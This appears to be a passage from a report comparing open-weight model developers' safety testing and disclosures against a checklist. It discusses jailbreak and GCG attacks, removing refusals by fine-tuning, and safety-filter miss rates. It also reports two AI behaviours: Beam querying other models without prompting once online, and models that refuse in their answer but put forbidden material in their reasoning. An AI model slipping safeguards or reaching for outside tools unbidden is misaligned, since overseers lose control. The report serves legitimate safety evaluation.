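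Simkin and colleagues illustrate the method with disinformation, whose score falls from 49 to 5 after NVIDIA blocks toxic prompts, limits how fast people can use the model and adds a hidden watermark. The formula can't produce 49 from the permitted values, so the numbers are probably just illustrative. People who run the model themselves can leave out the first two measures, and often the third. According to the framework, there are fewer ways to reduce the risks of a model people can download. It still lists withdrawing a model from the market as a last resort, though existing copies would stay in use.

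The framework names some suitable tests. It lists cyberattacks and CBRN weapons among the hazards of frontier models, and suggests the WMDP quiz as a rough test of hazardous knowledge. It describes Garak, a free tool that tries many known attacks on a model, as a "highest-priority assessment" before release. The framework says model cards will contain the relevant data from risk evaluations. Ultra's main card has no results from WMDP or Garak, though they may be in the safety subcard it links to. Outsiders can also download the model and run both tests themselves.

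### Ai2's OLMo models

Ai2 is more open than NVIDIA. For OLMo 2 and Olmo 3, it published the training text, the code that processed it, and many checkpoints saved during training, so researchers can see when a model acquired an ability. Ai2 justifies this openness mainly on scientific grounds, arguing that researchers can't properly study a language model without access to its data and training. It released an update, Olmo 3.1, in December 2025.

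Ai2's safety data is also public. The fine-tuning data for OLMo 2 includes about 111,000 safety examples, more than twice as many as NVIDIA's English set. WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak each supply 50,000, covering harmful requests, attempts to trick a model, and harmless requests that look dangerous. The other 11,000 or so come from CoCoNot, which covers requests that a model shouldn't simply carry out. Researchers can read both Ai2's and NVIDIA's data and compare the policies each one trains a model to follow, though the number of examples doesn't show which model is safer.

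Ai2 averaged the results of several content-safety tests, including one that penalises a model for refusing harmless requests. An average can hide a poor result in one category. Ai2 warns in the OLMo 2 model card that the model has had limited safety training and can produce problematic output.

Most of OLMo 2's training text comes from DCLM, a public collection of web pages filtered for quality. A quality filter removes spam and badly written pages, but it isn't designed to remove well-written virology papers and might even increase their share of the remaining text.

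The largest OLMo models have 32 billion parameters and are well behind the best open models, so they don't need the full set of tests that a model like Ergo needs. A knowledge quiz on the base model would still take little effort, and a low score would be reassuring.

### Searching a corpus for dangerous text

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a published corpus of one billion documents contains practical instructions for modifying viruses. No one can read all of it, so the researcher starts by searching for a list of technical terms, as O'Brien and colleagues did for their filter. The search flags 8% of the documents, or 80 million.

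Most of these documents will be harmless, since news stories and textbooks use the same terms. Specialists therefore read a random sample of 400 and find that 20, or 5%, contain practical instructions. This suggests about four million such documents among the 80 million, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3.3% to 7.6%, or 2.6 million to 6.1 million documents.

The list will also have missed some. The specialists read 3,000 of the 920 million unflagged documents and find no instructions. By the rule for zero successes, the true share could still be as high as 3 ÷ 3,000 = 0.1%, and

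0.001 × 920 million = 920,000 documents

So even if a sample of 3,000 contained no dangerous documents, the full dataset could still contain almost a million. These could easily include documents in other languages if the researcher used only English terms.

A search like this is better at disproving a claim than at confirming one. If a developer says it removed instructions for modifying viruses and outsiders find millions of examples, the claim is false. Finding none is weaker evidence, because the developer may have used such text in the data it didn't release, which for Nemotron 3 Ultra could be about 2.8 trillion tokens.

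Outsiders can also search the released training data for questions from a dangerous-capability test. A model that has seen the questions may score well without having any wider ability. NVIDIA made synthetic training questions from many public benchmarks and writes that it held back the portions used for testing, which others can check in the released data. Ai2 offers a related tool, OLMoTrace, which finds passages in a model's answer that appear word for word in its training data.

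### What the data can't show

Searching a training corpus for dangerous text can't prove whether a model is dangerous, because a model doesn't retain everything in the corpus and can infer dangerous information from harmless facts.

Reinforcement learning creates a further difficulty, because a model can acquire a skill through practice that no document in the corpus spells out. NVIDIA reports scores for Ultra after each stage that followed the base model's training:

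| Test | After training on written examples | After reinforcement learning | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.0, tasks on a computer's command line | 34.5 | 44.5 | 54.0 |
| BrowseComp, finding obscure facts on the web | 14.3 | 31.0 | 44.4 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, fixing software | 63.5 | 65.8 | 71.7 |

The finished model gained more than a third of its score on the command-line test after the main stage of training on written examples. A short round of further examples produced some of that gain, but most of the later training was practice, with rewards or guidance from teacher models. Hackers work on the command line, so someone who looked only at the written examples could badly underestimate the model's ability to attack a network. The omission of a cybersecurity test is especially hard to justify because NVIDIA recommends Ultra for uses that include IT security.

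Open data does make some capability tests better. A researcher could take the base model and repeat the training on written examples without the safety data. This would produce a version that had never learned to refuse from those examples, and would avoid the damage that removing refusals afterwards can do. According to the technical report, that stage used up to 204,800 × 294,912 tokens, followed by 19,200 × 515,000, or about 70 billion altogether. The compute would be

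6 × 55 billion × 70 billion ≈ 2.3 × 10²² operations

If each processor performed 3 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and cost $2 an hour to rent, the bill would be about $43,000, which a university group could afford. But the resulting model would lack the later reinforcement learning, so it would be a much weaker agent than the released model.

### Whether open data helps safety more than misuse

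Supporters of openness can point to experiments that would be very hard without a public corpus and working code. For example, to find out what a data filter does, researchers need to train models that differ only in their data. Outsiders can also correct a developer's description of its own data, and other developers can reuse good safety examples, just as NVIDIA adapted its own earlier set.

The case against publishing training data is strongest for data that someone has already sorted. O'Brien and colleagues expected that an attacker trying to restore filtered knowledge would find good training text harder to get than computing power. If a developer removed dangerous biology from its corpus and then published the removed documents, it would give the attacker that text. A detailed training recipe also helps other developers, including those who do no safety work, build more capable models.

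Publishing most training text seems to add little danger. The web pages and medical papers in these corpora were already public, and an attacker who wants a harmful model will usually find it easier to fine-tune released weights than to search trillions of tokens. The weights are the main risk, and both developers publish them anyway, so publishing the ordinary training data as well probably does more good than harm.

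Datasets of attack material deserve more caution. One of NVIDIA's datasets is called "Synthetic Malicious Code and Agentic Security", and the card gives neither its size nor the model that generated it. Safety researchers would learn a lot from this dataset, but it might also help people who write malware. A sensible compromise would be to describe it in detail, publish harmless samples and let vetted researchers see the rest. The same approach would suit documents that a filter removed.

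### Both developers on the checklist

For NVIDIA, "none found" means the item did not appear in the technical report, the main model card or the results of the two searches on 6 December 2026. A dash means the item is undecided.

| Item | Nemotron 3 Ultra | OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous domains tested | None found | – |
| Tests with refusals removed | None found | – |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | None found | – |
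| Data filtering | Claimed | Reproducible by outsiders for general clean-up; – for dangerous subjects |
| Tested durability of safeguards | None found | – |
| Outside review | None found | – |
| A stated release rule | Claimed | – |
| Arrangements after release | Claimed, a channel for reporting problems | – |

NVIDIA's mark for filtering is based on a general statement in its framework that it removes examples likely to increase misuse, such as known images of child sexual abuse. The filters it describes for Ultra target malformed examples, repetitive reasoning and nationalistic political content. The political filter uses keyword lists, so NVIDIA could use similar lists for a first pass at finding dangerous biology content.

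*Nvidia's Nemotron Goes Big* calls Ultra a "fully documented" base for developers to adapt. NVIDIA did document almost fully how it built the model, but it published much less about the model's dangers than OpenAI did for gpt-oss, a far smaller model with closed training data.

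## IBM Granite and Microsoft Phi: documents written for business users

Before a company builds on an open-weight model, its compliance and security staff usually have to approve it. They want to know whether the training data could lead to a lawsuit and whether the downloaded file is genuine. IBM writes for these readers. Its *Responsible Use Guide* addresses business executives, product managers and developers, and *Granite 4.2* lists signed files and an ISO certificate among the features of IBM's newest open language models. Microsoft's report on Phi-4 concentrates on harmful content and attempts to get around refusals. Neither company's main documents report a test of whether the models could help someone make a weapon or attack a network.

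### Where Granite's training data comes from

IBM keeps a record of every document it trains on and of most of those it discards, according to IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI*. IBM tags each document with its licence status and other properties, and the tracking system connects to the company's data governance review. IBM says it avoided copyrighted material and websites hosted outside the United States and the EU. It filtered the rest for hate speech, profanity, bias and pirated content. This openness about data helped Granite earn a record score on a Stanford transparency index.

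IBM also protects customers against copyright claims when they use its models on watsonx, its AI platform. This protection may not cover people who download the weights from Hugging Face.

These measures deal with legal and reputational risk. IBM's *Granite 4.1 LLMs* gives the share of each kind of text in each phase of training, including a "technical" category of scientific papers, documentation and manuals. The amounts come to

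(10 × 10.5%) + (2 × 10%) + (2 × 12.5%) = 1.5 trillion tokens

or about a tenth of the total. A reader concerned about biological weapons would want to know what IBM removed from that tenth, and the article doesn't mention any filter for dangerous science.

Granite also learns from about 80 written policies on sensitive topics. For each policy, IBM generates example questions and answers that teach the model how to respond and when to decline.

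### What the certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. An auditor checks the organisation's policies, data practices and safeguards against it. Gauthier and Leist report in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001* that the audit firm Schellman examined IBM's management system for the Granite language models in under three months and found no departures from the standard.

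The certificate is good evidence that IBM has a documented process and follows it. But a company whose process doesn't include a test for cyberattack capability can pass the audit without running one. Schellman also finished the original audit before IBM launched Granite 4.0 in October 2025, so that audit can't have covered any tests of Granite 4.2, which came out in August 2026.

IBM hopes that certification will persuade companies to trust open models as they trust its other products. That trust is reasonable for companies worried about sloppy record-keeping, but the certificate does not mean that an outsider has judged the model harmless.

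### What a signature shows

IBM cryptographically signs its Granite model files. Signing software computes a short fingerprint of each file and signs the fingerprints with a key tied to IBM's identity. A downloader's software then recomputes the fingerprints and checks the signature. If even one number in the weights has changed, the fingerprints won't match. IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* describes the feature as experimental and gives the commands for running the check.

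IBM's signature is useful because other people republish open models. For example, another user hosts a copy of Granite 4.2 30B on Hugging Face. A company that downloaded that copy could use the signature to confirm that nobody had removed the model's refusals or added a hidden fault.

A valid signature shows only that the file is the one IBM released, not that the model is safe. Signing also doesn't hinder an attacker, who can download the genuine file, alter it and skip the signature check. A fine-tuned version will fail the check even if the changes are harmless.

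### The bug bounty and Granite Guardian

IBM offers up to $100,000 in total to researchers who find ways around Granite's safeguards, according to IBM Research's *IBM further strengthens Granite for enterprise deployment with HackerOne*. HackerOne, a security company, invites the participants. Granite Guardian, a second model that checks for harmful text, runs alongside Granite during the attacks because IBM expects businesses to use the two together. IBM uses successful attacks to create new training examples.

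Paying outsiders to find faults is good practice, and it continues after release, but the programme tests a configuration that an attacker with the weights wouldn't use. IBM reports that attacks from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, succeed only 0.03% of the time with Guardian on. The same announcement doesn't include the rate with Guardian off, which would be more relevant to an open release.

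The model card for a later version, IBM Research's *Granite Guardian 4.1 8B*, shows how much the filter misses. IBM reports F1 scores, which combine precision P (the share of flagged texts that are harmful) with recall R (the share of harmful texts that the filter flags):

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

On HarmBench prompts, Guardian scored 0.78 without step-by-step reasoning. If every prompt in that test was harmful, the filter could not flag a harmless one by mistake, so P = 1 and

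R = 0.78 ÷ (2 − 0.78) ≈ 0.64

Guardian would then have missed more than a third of the harmful prompts. The 0.03% figure probably also depends on Granite's own refusals and on Guardian checking the answers. Guardian 4.1 averaged 0.79 across ten safety benchmarks, compared with 0.81 for version 3.3.

Guardian's built-in categories include violence, profanity, social bias and unethical behaviour, but none is specific to CBRN weapons or cyberattacks. The general "harm" category may catch such requests, and users can write their own criteria. IBM trained and tested Guardian 4.1 only in English, but tested Granite 4.2 in twelve languages. Some outside evidence suggests that earlier versions of Guardian also work in other languages. IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* reports that the best Guardian models scored 85% to 86% on GuardBench, a set of 40 tests from the European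 Commission's Joint Research Centre that includes French, German, Italian and Spanish.

### Missing safety scores for Granite 4.2

IBM's April 2026 model card, *granite-4.1-8b*, includes three content-safety results for each size of Granite 4.1. Hugging Face's *granite-4.2-30b* reproduces the Granite 4.2 card, whose results table has no content-safety results. Higher scores are better on every test below.

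| Test | Granite 4.1 30B | Granite 4.2 30B |
|---|---|---|
| SALAD-Bench, content safety | 96.41 | Not in the table |
| AttaQ, content safety | 85.76 | Not in the table |
| Tulu 3 safety average | 78.19 | Not in the table |
| GPQA, difficult science questions | 45.76 | 66.41 |
| MMLU-Pro, knowledge and reasoning | 64.09 | 77.60 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, fixing software | Not in the table | 57.00 |

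IBM's product page for Granite 4.2 also lists nine benchmarks, none of which measures safety. The page refers readers to a technical blog for more detail on the training, which may include safety scores. The earlier scores can't be assumed to apply to Granite 4.2, because IBM trained it much further, and even harmless training can weaken refusals. Refusals also matter more in the new model because it is much better at science questions.

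IBM plans to work with Hirundo on unlearning, to reduce undesirable outputs without retraining the whole model (IBM Research's *Granite 4.2 brings native reasoning to enterprise agents*). Fine-tuning has often reversed unlearning in other models, so IBM would need to test whether the change survives fine-tuning.

### Safety training and red-teaming for Phi-4

Microsoft developed its safety method, called "break-fix", on the earlier Phi-3 models. A red team looks for harmful behaviour, the developers train the model on examples that correct it, and the cycle repeats. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) lists the topics the red team covered, including hate speech, sexual content, violence, and phishing and cybersecurity.

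The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes simulated conversations in which OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user and graded Phi-4's replies for harm on a scale from 0 to 7. The "defect rate" is the share of replies at or above a chosen grade. In conversations designed to get around refusals, Phi-4 had a defect rate of 7.3%, lower than the Mistral, Gemma and Llama models in the comparison. When asked to continue harmful text, it had a rate of 3.6%, higher than all of them. The two rates aren't comparable, because Microsoft counted replies with any harm in the first test but only those graded 3 or higher in the second.

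Microsoft's AI Red Team then spent two weeks attacking the model, posing as ordinary and hostile users. The team found several risky behaviours, which the developers addressed with more training. It also reported "strong defenses" against hostile prompts but gave no success rate. The team is independent of the developers but works for Microsoft, so this isn't an outside review.

One of the team's tests was too weak for an open-weight model. A method called GCG uses a model's weights to search for a string of characters that makes the model comply with harmful requests. The team ran GCG on Phi-3-medium and found that the resulting strings didn't work on Phi-4. But anyone who downloads Phi-4 can run GCG on it directly, which is a stronger attack.

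*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) credits Microsoft with describing its red-teaming and reporting safety results for Phi-4, but notes that the results don't cover CBRN risks.

### Newer and larger Microsoft releases

Microsoft released Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B in March 2026. The researchers recommend it as a starting point for agents that operate desktop, web and mobile interfaces, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Phi-4's safety results come from conversations, so they provide little evidence of what an agent might do with a mouse and keyboard.

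Microsoft has also published a large open model, MAI-DS-R1, which it trained from the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1. systems-analysis.ru's *MAI (Microsoft)* reports that the extra training included about 350,000 examples on subjects the original model tended to avoid, and that Microsoft tested safety partly with HarmBench. Microsoft reported that MAI-DS-R1 answered 99.3% of questions on previously blocked topics. The company stopped hosting the model in February 2026, but the weights are still available.

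### What Microsoft's framework requires

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) covers CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations, advanced autonomy, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The last two are new since the 2025 version, and Microsoft hasn't yet set thresholds for them. None of the twelve policies in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* is from IBM.

Microsoft first screens a model with general benchmarks in areas such as science, planning and software engineering. If the model shows frontier capabilities, Microsoft tests it for specific dangers and rates each as low, medium, high or critical. In biology, for example, a model is rated high if it gives someone with a general scientific education meaningful help in developing and delivering a known threat. Microsoft may release a model only if every rating is low or medium with safeguards in place,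 and otherwise has to pause.

Some of Microsoft's rules suit open weights. Testers have to try fine-tuning or better tools to draw out a capability, and giving users a new way to fine-tune a model can trigger another assessment. But Microsoft, like Amazon, counts refusals and monitoring among the safeguards that can make a model acceptable. Its definition of low CBRN risk includes a model that "does not respond" to dangerous queries, so fine-tuning alone could raise an open model's rating by removing refusals.

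The Phi models almost certainly fall outside the framework. Microsoft screens models that are subject to the frontier requirements of the EU, California or New York, and the lowest of those thresholds is 10²⁵ training operations. With 14 billion parameters, Phi-4 would need

10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 14 billion) ≈ 119 trillion tokens

to reach it. Phi-4 also came out a month before the first version of the framework. Being outside the framework is different from being below its danger thresholds, though, and Microsoft's report on Phi-4 gives no rating for any of the tracked dangers.

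Microsoft's current rules probably wouldn't require screening MAI-DS-R1 either, despite its size. Microsoft screens a retrained model only if the retraining used more than a third of the original's compute. DeepSeek used about 14.8 trillion tokens for the main training, so a third would be nearly 5 trillion. The 350,000 retraining examples would have to average about 14 million tokens each to reach that. The rule makes sense if the original developer tested the model for severe risks, but if nobody did, the retrained model can go untested too.

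### Whether small models need severe-risk tests

Microsoft writes that its framework avoids "imposing requirements on less capable models". The argument for this is that small models lack the knowledge and reliability to help with a major attack, and that an attacker could download a better model anyway.

There is good evidence that small models know less. Granite 4.1 30B answered only 6.8% of questions correctly on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, and Microsoft acknowledges that Phi-4's size limits its factual knowledge. Someone trying to grow a virus needs many obscure facts, and a model that invents them could ruin the work. Granite 4.2 30B fails most tasks on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, scoring 29.2. It fixes 57% of the bugs in SWE-Bench Verified, but most of those would take a programmer less than an hour, while Microsoft's threshold for high autonomy is several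 days of work.

But a model can become much more capable without getting larger. IBM built Granite 4.2 30B on the same base model as Granite 4.1 30B and released it four months later, with a GPQA score more than 20 points higher than its predecessor's. The test settings may have differed, and some of the gain comes from letting the model reason at length before it answers, but an attacker would let it do that too. Granite 4.1 8B matches or beats IBM's 32-billion-parameter model from October 2025 on many benchmarks. A size limit that was safe in 2025 could therefore be too high a year later.

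Tools also make up for some of what a small model doesn't know. Microsoft says a search engine would reduce Phi-4's factual errors, and IBM trained the larger Granite 4.2 models for search and terminal-based coding.

The argument that better models are available is stronger, since GLM-5.3 and other large open models are far better at hacking. But they need much more expensive hardware. At 8 bits per parameter, Granite 4.2 30B's weights take up about 30 gigabytes and the 8-billion-parameter version's about 8, so the smaller model fits on an ordinary laptop. The fairest comparison is with other models that run on the same machine. DataNorth's *IBM releases Granite 4.2* compares the 30B with Qwen3.8-27B and Muse Glimmer 30B, so Granite has open competitors of similar size.

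Like OLMo, Granite and Phi are small enough to justify fewer tests, but a biology quiz and a set of hacking challenges would still be worth running. Microsoft could reasonably have expected low scores from Phi-4 in January 2025. The lack of a published hacking test for Granite 4.2 is harder to excuse, because IBM trained that model to write software and use a command line.

### Both developers on the checklist

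"None found" means the item did not appear in the Granite documents discussed here or in the safety sections of the Phi-4 report, as of 6 December 2026. A dash means the item is undecided.

| Item | Granite 4.1 and 4.2 | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous domains tested | None found | None found |
| Tests with refusals removed | None found | None found |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | None found | None found |
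| Data filtering | Claimed, for hate speech, profanity, bias and pirated content | Claimed, as "carefully curated" data |
| Tested durability of safeguards | Claimed, against hostile prompts with Guardian on | Claimed, against hostile prompts |
| Outside review | Reviewed by outsiders for IBM's management system; none found for dangerous capabilities | None found |
| A stated release rule | None found | None found for a model of this size |
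| Arrangements after release | Claimed, a bug bounty | – |

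## Venture-backed startups: what new American developers published

American startups released several large open-weight models in 2026, including Reflection AI's Beam and Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling. Thinking Machines reports running the two tests that matter most for open weights, one with the model's refusals removed and one after adversarial fine-tuning. Among the larger American developers, only OpenAI has shown that it ran both. Reflection promised to publish safety results with Beam's weights, but its technical report leaves filtering training data for specific harms to future work.

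### The startups and the models they started from

Some startups train a model from scratch, while others retrain one that another company has published.

| Released | Model | Maker | Total parameters | Active per token | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | INTELLECT-2 | Prime Intellect | 32B | all | QwQ-32B, from Alibaba (China) |
| August 2025 | Hermes 4 405B | Nous Research | 405B | all | Llama 3.1, from Meta |
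| November 2025 | Cogito v2.1 | Deep Cogito | 671B | 37B | DeepSeek-V3-Base, from DeepSeek (China) |
| November 2025 | INTELLECT-3 | Prime Intellect | 106B | 12B | GLM-4.5-Air-Base, from Z.ai (China) |
| December 2025 | Rnj-1 | Essential AI | 8B | all | From scratch |
| January 2026 | Trinity Large | Arcee AI | 400B | 13B | From scratch |
| 15 July 2026 | Inkling | Thinking Machines | 975B | 41B | From scratch |
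| 30 July 2026 | Inkling-Small | Thinking Machines | 276B | 12B | – |
| 16 October 2026 | Beam | Reflection AI | 501B | 23B | From scratch |
| By December 2026 | Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines | 594B | 17B | – |

Willison's *Inkling* (2026) gives the sizes of the first two Inkling models, and Artificial Analysis' *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*, a comparison of open-weight models, gives the size of Inkling 2 Small. The rows for Prime Intellect, Nous Research, Essential AI and Deep Cogito give widely published figures without a first-hand source. These rows stop at 2025, and the four companies may have released newer models since.

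Arcee took the unusual step of also publishing Trinity-Large-TrueBase, a copy of Trinity Large saved after 10 trillion tokens of training, before Arcee taught it to follow instructions. VentureBeat presents TrueBase as a way for companies in highly regulated industries to audit a model and do their own alignment training. That may suit a bank with a capable technical team, but the release leaves safety training to whoever downloads the model. Like NVIDIA's base model, TrueBase is also convenient for testers.

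### What Reflection promised for Beam

Reflection raised $2 billion in October 2025, partly to invest in safety, evaluation and responsible deployment, according to SiliconANGLE's *Reflection AI lands $2B at $8B valuation to expand frontier AI infrastructure* (2025). eeNews Europe quotes the company's view that AI safety should come from "rigorous science conducted in the open" rather than secrecy. Reflection acknowledged that people could misuse open models, and said it was working on evaluation frameworks and security research. At the time, it planned to publish its weights but keep its datasets and training pipelines private, according to eWeek's *Ex-DeepMind Staff Raise $2B to Challenge China's AI Edge*.

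When Reflection previewed Beam on 5 October 2026, the model was still going through final red-teaming and evaluation, and only selected users on a waitlist could try it (Constantin, 2026, *Reflection's first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China's GLM-5.2*). The company promised to publish its safety results in a technical report alongside the weights and to open-source its internal safety tests (Pogorelec, 2026, *Reflection's Beam trails top open models on coding tests*).

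Reflection's promises were good because results are more useful when they arrive with the weights than when they come later. Meta promised its full evaluation report on Muse Spark Open only for "soon" after release. But Reflection released the weights 11 days after the preview, so it had little time to act on anything it found in the last tests. By comparison, OpenAI gave itself 14 business days just to carry out its reviewers' suggestions for gpt-oss.

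### How Reflection trained Beam, and what that means for testing

Reflection trained a separate safety and alignment model from the same starting checkpoint as its main model, then combined the two through distillation. The combined model may not match the safety model's behavior exactly, so refusal tests have to be run on the combined model.

This method probably left Reflection with a version of Beam that could code and act as an agent but had not yet received most of its safety training. That version would be ideal for dangerous-capability tests, because testers would have few refusals to remove.

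Cybersecurity is the most important domain to test. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the strongest open model for cyber tasks when it came out. In Reflection's own comparison, Beam scored 80.1 to GLM-5.2's 81.0 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, and 44.4 to 44.0 on DeepSWE, which tests programming. Beam could still be much worse at hacking, but these scores are a good reason to test it.

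Beam learned much of this through practice. Reflection used 6,144 NVIDIA GB300 processors for just under four weeks of main training, then about 10,500 for four weeks of reinforcement learning. Beam's scores were still rising when the reinforcement learning ended, so someone with enough computing power could probably improve the model by training it further. A worst-case test should therefore include more practice on hacking tasks as well as removing refusals.

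Beam also got better at browsing the web, although that phase of its training included no browsing tasks. When Reflection gave it web access, it began querying other language models and using text-recognition services to read documents. Pogorelec advises users to log this behaviour before they give Beam network access. The behaviour also affects how testers should measure dangerous knowledge, because a model that fails a biology quiz offline might get the answer from a more capable model online.

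### What came with the weights

On 16 October, Reflection published the standard weights, several compressed versions, and recipes for fine-tuning. It also released tools that measure how customising Beam changes its abilities and safety guardrails, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Reflection AI open-sources Beam's weights, post-training recipes*. A company adapting Beam can use these tools to check whether fine-tuning has weakened the model's refusals. The tools may be some or all of the internal tests Reflection had promised to open-source. They don't replace published results for the model Reflection released.

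Reflection trained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes only a general clean-up of the training data, so it is safest to assume that Reflection made no special effort to remove dangerous biological information.

Reflection AI seems to have an unpublished release rule. In an advertisement for a safety lead, the company writes that this person will check that every release meets "the lab's risk thresholds" before it ships. The advertisement doesn't specify the thresholds, and it isn't evidence that anyone held the job when Beam came out.

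### Thinking Machines' tests of Inkling

Thinking Machines released Inkling under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, according to its *Inkling Model Card* (2026). Before release, the company tested the model for everyday harms and dangerous capabilities. The tests for everyday harms covered flattery, manipulation, emotional dependence on the model and the encouragement of delusions. Outside red-teamers held long conversations with it to find problems that a single question would miss. Because Inkling accepts images and audio as well as text, the company also checked whether its safety behaviour was consistent across all three (Thinking Machines' *Inkling-NVFP4*).

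For CBRN and cyber risks, Thinking Machines assessed both the model's knowledge and how much it could help someone carry out a procedure. NVIDIA, which also offers Inkling, lists further tests for loss of control, strategic deception and sabotage. It also lists "refusal-suppressed variants", which Thinking Machines used to estimate what the model could do without its safeguards. Such an estimate is the second item on the checklist.

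Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* adds adversarial fine-tuning, tests by four named outside groups before release, and a comparison with the risk from existing models. The company's general rule is to choose the most open option the evidence supports and to stage releases while defenders prepare. The rule is sensible, but an outsider can't apply it without knowing what evidence would have led the company to keep the weights private.

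When Thinking Machines released Inkling on 15 July, it only previewed Inkling-Small and said it would release the weights after testing. The company's *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) gives the release date as 30 July. The delay may have had as much to do with quality as with safety, but it meant the company could still change the smaller model after people had started using the larger one.

Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, found Inkling's card much shorter than he expects from American labs and saw almost nothing of interest in the separate document on training data. His criticism of the data document is serious because Inkling trained on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video, enough to put it just past the EU's compute threshold by the usual estimate. The card's length matters less, since Thinking Machines put some of the most important safety information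 in a separate article on open weights.

None of this establishes how risky Inkling 2 Small is, because it is a newer model that needs its own tests. It scored 31 on Artificial Analysis' general capability index, against 32 for GLM-5.3, which can build working cyberattacks. The score doesn't show that Inkling 2 Small can build them too, but it makes a cybersecurity test much more important than it would be for the lower-scoring models near Beam on the index.

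### Beam and Inkling on the checklist

A dash means the item is undecided.

| Item | Beam | Inkling |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous domains tested | – | Claimed, including CBRN, cyber and loss of control |
| Tests with refusals removed | – | Claimed |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | – | Claimed |
| Data filtering | Claimed, for general clean-up only | – |
| Tested durability of safeguards | – | – |
| Outside review | – | Claimed, four named groups |
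| A stated release rule | Claimed, unpublished thresholds | Claimed |
| Arrangements after release | Claimed, tools for checking customised versions | Claimed, support for defenders and safety researchers |

Inkling's marks are conservative. Several would rise if scores were published with enough detail about the method, and an account from any of the four outside groups could raise the mark for review. Even so, Thinking Machines claims more of the relevant tests for Inkling than Google claimed for Gemma 3 or Meta for Llama 4. All eight items remain undecided for Arcee's Trinity Large.

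### When an American company retrains a Chinese model

Deep Cogito and Prime Intellect each took a Chinese base model and trained it further. This saves most of the cost of building a large model, but it means that one company chose the original training data and another shaped the model's behavior. Nous Research did the same at a smaller scale, using Alibaba's Qwen3 for the 14-billion-parameter version of Hermes 4.

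Some evidence about the original model still applies after retraining.

| Finding about the original model | Does it apply to the retrained model? |
|---|---|
| It has a dangerous ability | Yes, unless new tests show that the ability has gone |
| It lacks a dangerous ability | No, because retraining may have added it |
| Its developer filtered the main training data | Partly, but the new training data needs its own account |
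| It refuses harmful requests | No, because retraining can weaken or replace its refusals |
| Adversarial fine-tuning made it only slightly more dangerous | No, because an attacker would now start from a different model |

Evidence that the original model has a dangerous capability therefore applies to a derived model more reliably than evidence that the original lacks one. If Z.ai found that a GLM base model knew a lot about growing viruses, Prime Intellect should assume that INTELLECT-3 does too. But Prime Intellect would still have to check INTELLECT-3's hacking ability even if Z.ai found the base model poor at hacking, because Prime Intellect trained the model further with reinforcement learning, which can add a lot of skill, as it did for Nemotron 3 Ultra.

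Refusals are the clearest case, because DeepSeek-V3-Base and GLM-4.5-Air-Base were not trained to refuse requests. Deep Cogito and Prime Intellect had to add that training themselves, so the refusal rates that DeepSeek and Z.ai measured on their own finished chat models are not reliable evidence of how the American versions behave.

A small company can reduce the work by running the original and retrained models on the same dangerous-capability tests. If the scores are about equal, the new release probably adds little risk, because anyone can already download the original. That argument depends on someone having tested the original properly. If the Chinese developer didn't and the American one assumes it did, both can release the model without a severe-risk test.

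Thinking Machines used data from existing open models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in the final phase of training Inkling (Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026)). Inkling doesn't contain Kimi's weights, but it may have acquired some of Kimi's knowledge and behavior.

Ubicloud, a cloud company, tested three open-weight models, including the later Kimi K2.6, and found cases where a model refused a request in its visible answer but included the forbidden material in its written reasoning. A test that grades only the final answer would miss this, so Thinking Machines would need to grade Inkling's reasoning as well to find out whether Inkling does the same.

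### Whether startups can afford the tests

Startups have fewer people than Google or Meta and may not employ the specialists needed for a biology test. Reflection had about 60 staff in October 2025. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, puts the number at around 230 a year later.

Money is a weak excuse for Reflection, though. FutureSearch estimates that it spends roughly $150 million a month on renting computing power from SpaceX alone, or

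$150 million ÷ (30 × 24) ≈ $208,000 an hour

Reflection therefore spends about as much on an hour of computing as the WMDP datasets and tests cost to make, and it can use the finished tests for free.

Running the biology part of the quiz is cheaper still. Suppose that a model writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning for each of the 1,273 questions. At the $4.25 per million output tokens that four companies charged for Muse Spark Open when it came out, according to Marshall, the whole test would cost

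1,273 × 5,000 × $4.25 ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ $27

Adversarial fine-tuning costs more, but not much compared with training a large model. The attack in *Deep Ignorance* used two processors for 17 hours on a model with 6.9 billion parameters. Beam uses 23 billion for each token, so the same amount of text would take very roughly

2 × 17 × (23 ÷ 6.9) ≈ 113 processor-hours

Beam's two main training runs took up to about 11 million processor-hours. Even if a serious attempt needed 100 times the computing estimated for it, it would add only about 0.1% to that total. The comparison ignores differences between processors and the difficulty of fitting Beam into memory, but neither would change the conclusion.

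The expensive tests are the ones that need people. It would be unreasonable to expect Essential AI to run a laboratory trial like Hong and colleagues' before releasing an 8-billion-parameter model. A small startup could instead run a quiz and some hacking challenges on a version of its model that doesn't refuse requests, publish the scores, and look for outside help if any scores were worrying. Ubicloud, a cloud computing company, managed to test three large open models.

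### Models behind the frontier

A startup can also argue that its model is too weak to add much risk. Someone looking for the most capable model to misuse would have little reason to choose Beam. FutureSearch reports that Beam scores about 17.7 on the Artificial Analysis index, while the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 46.5. Even Qwen3.8 27B, which has about a twentieth of Beam's total parameters, scores slightly higher than Beam, at 20.

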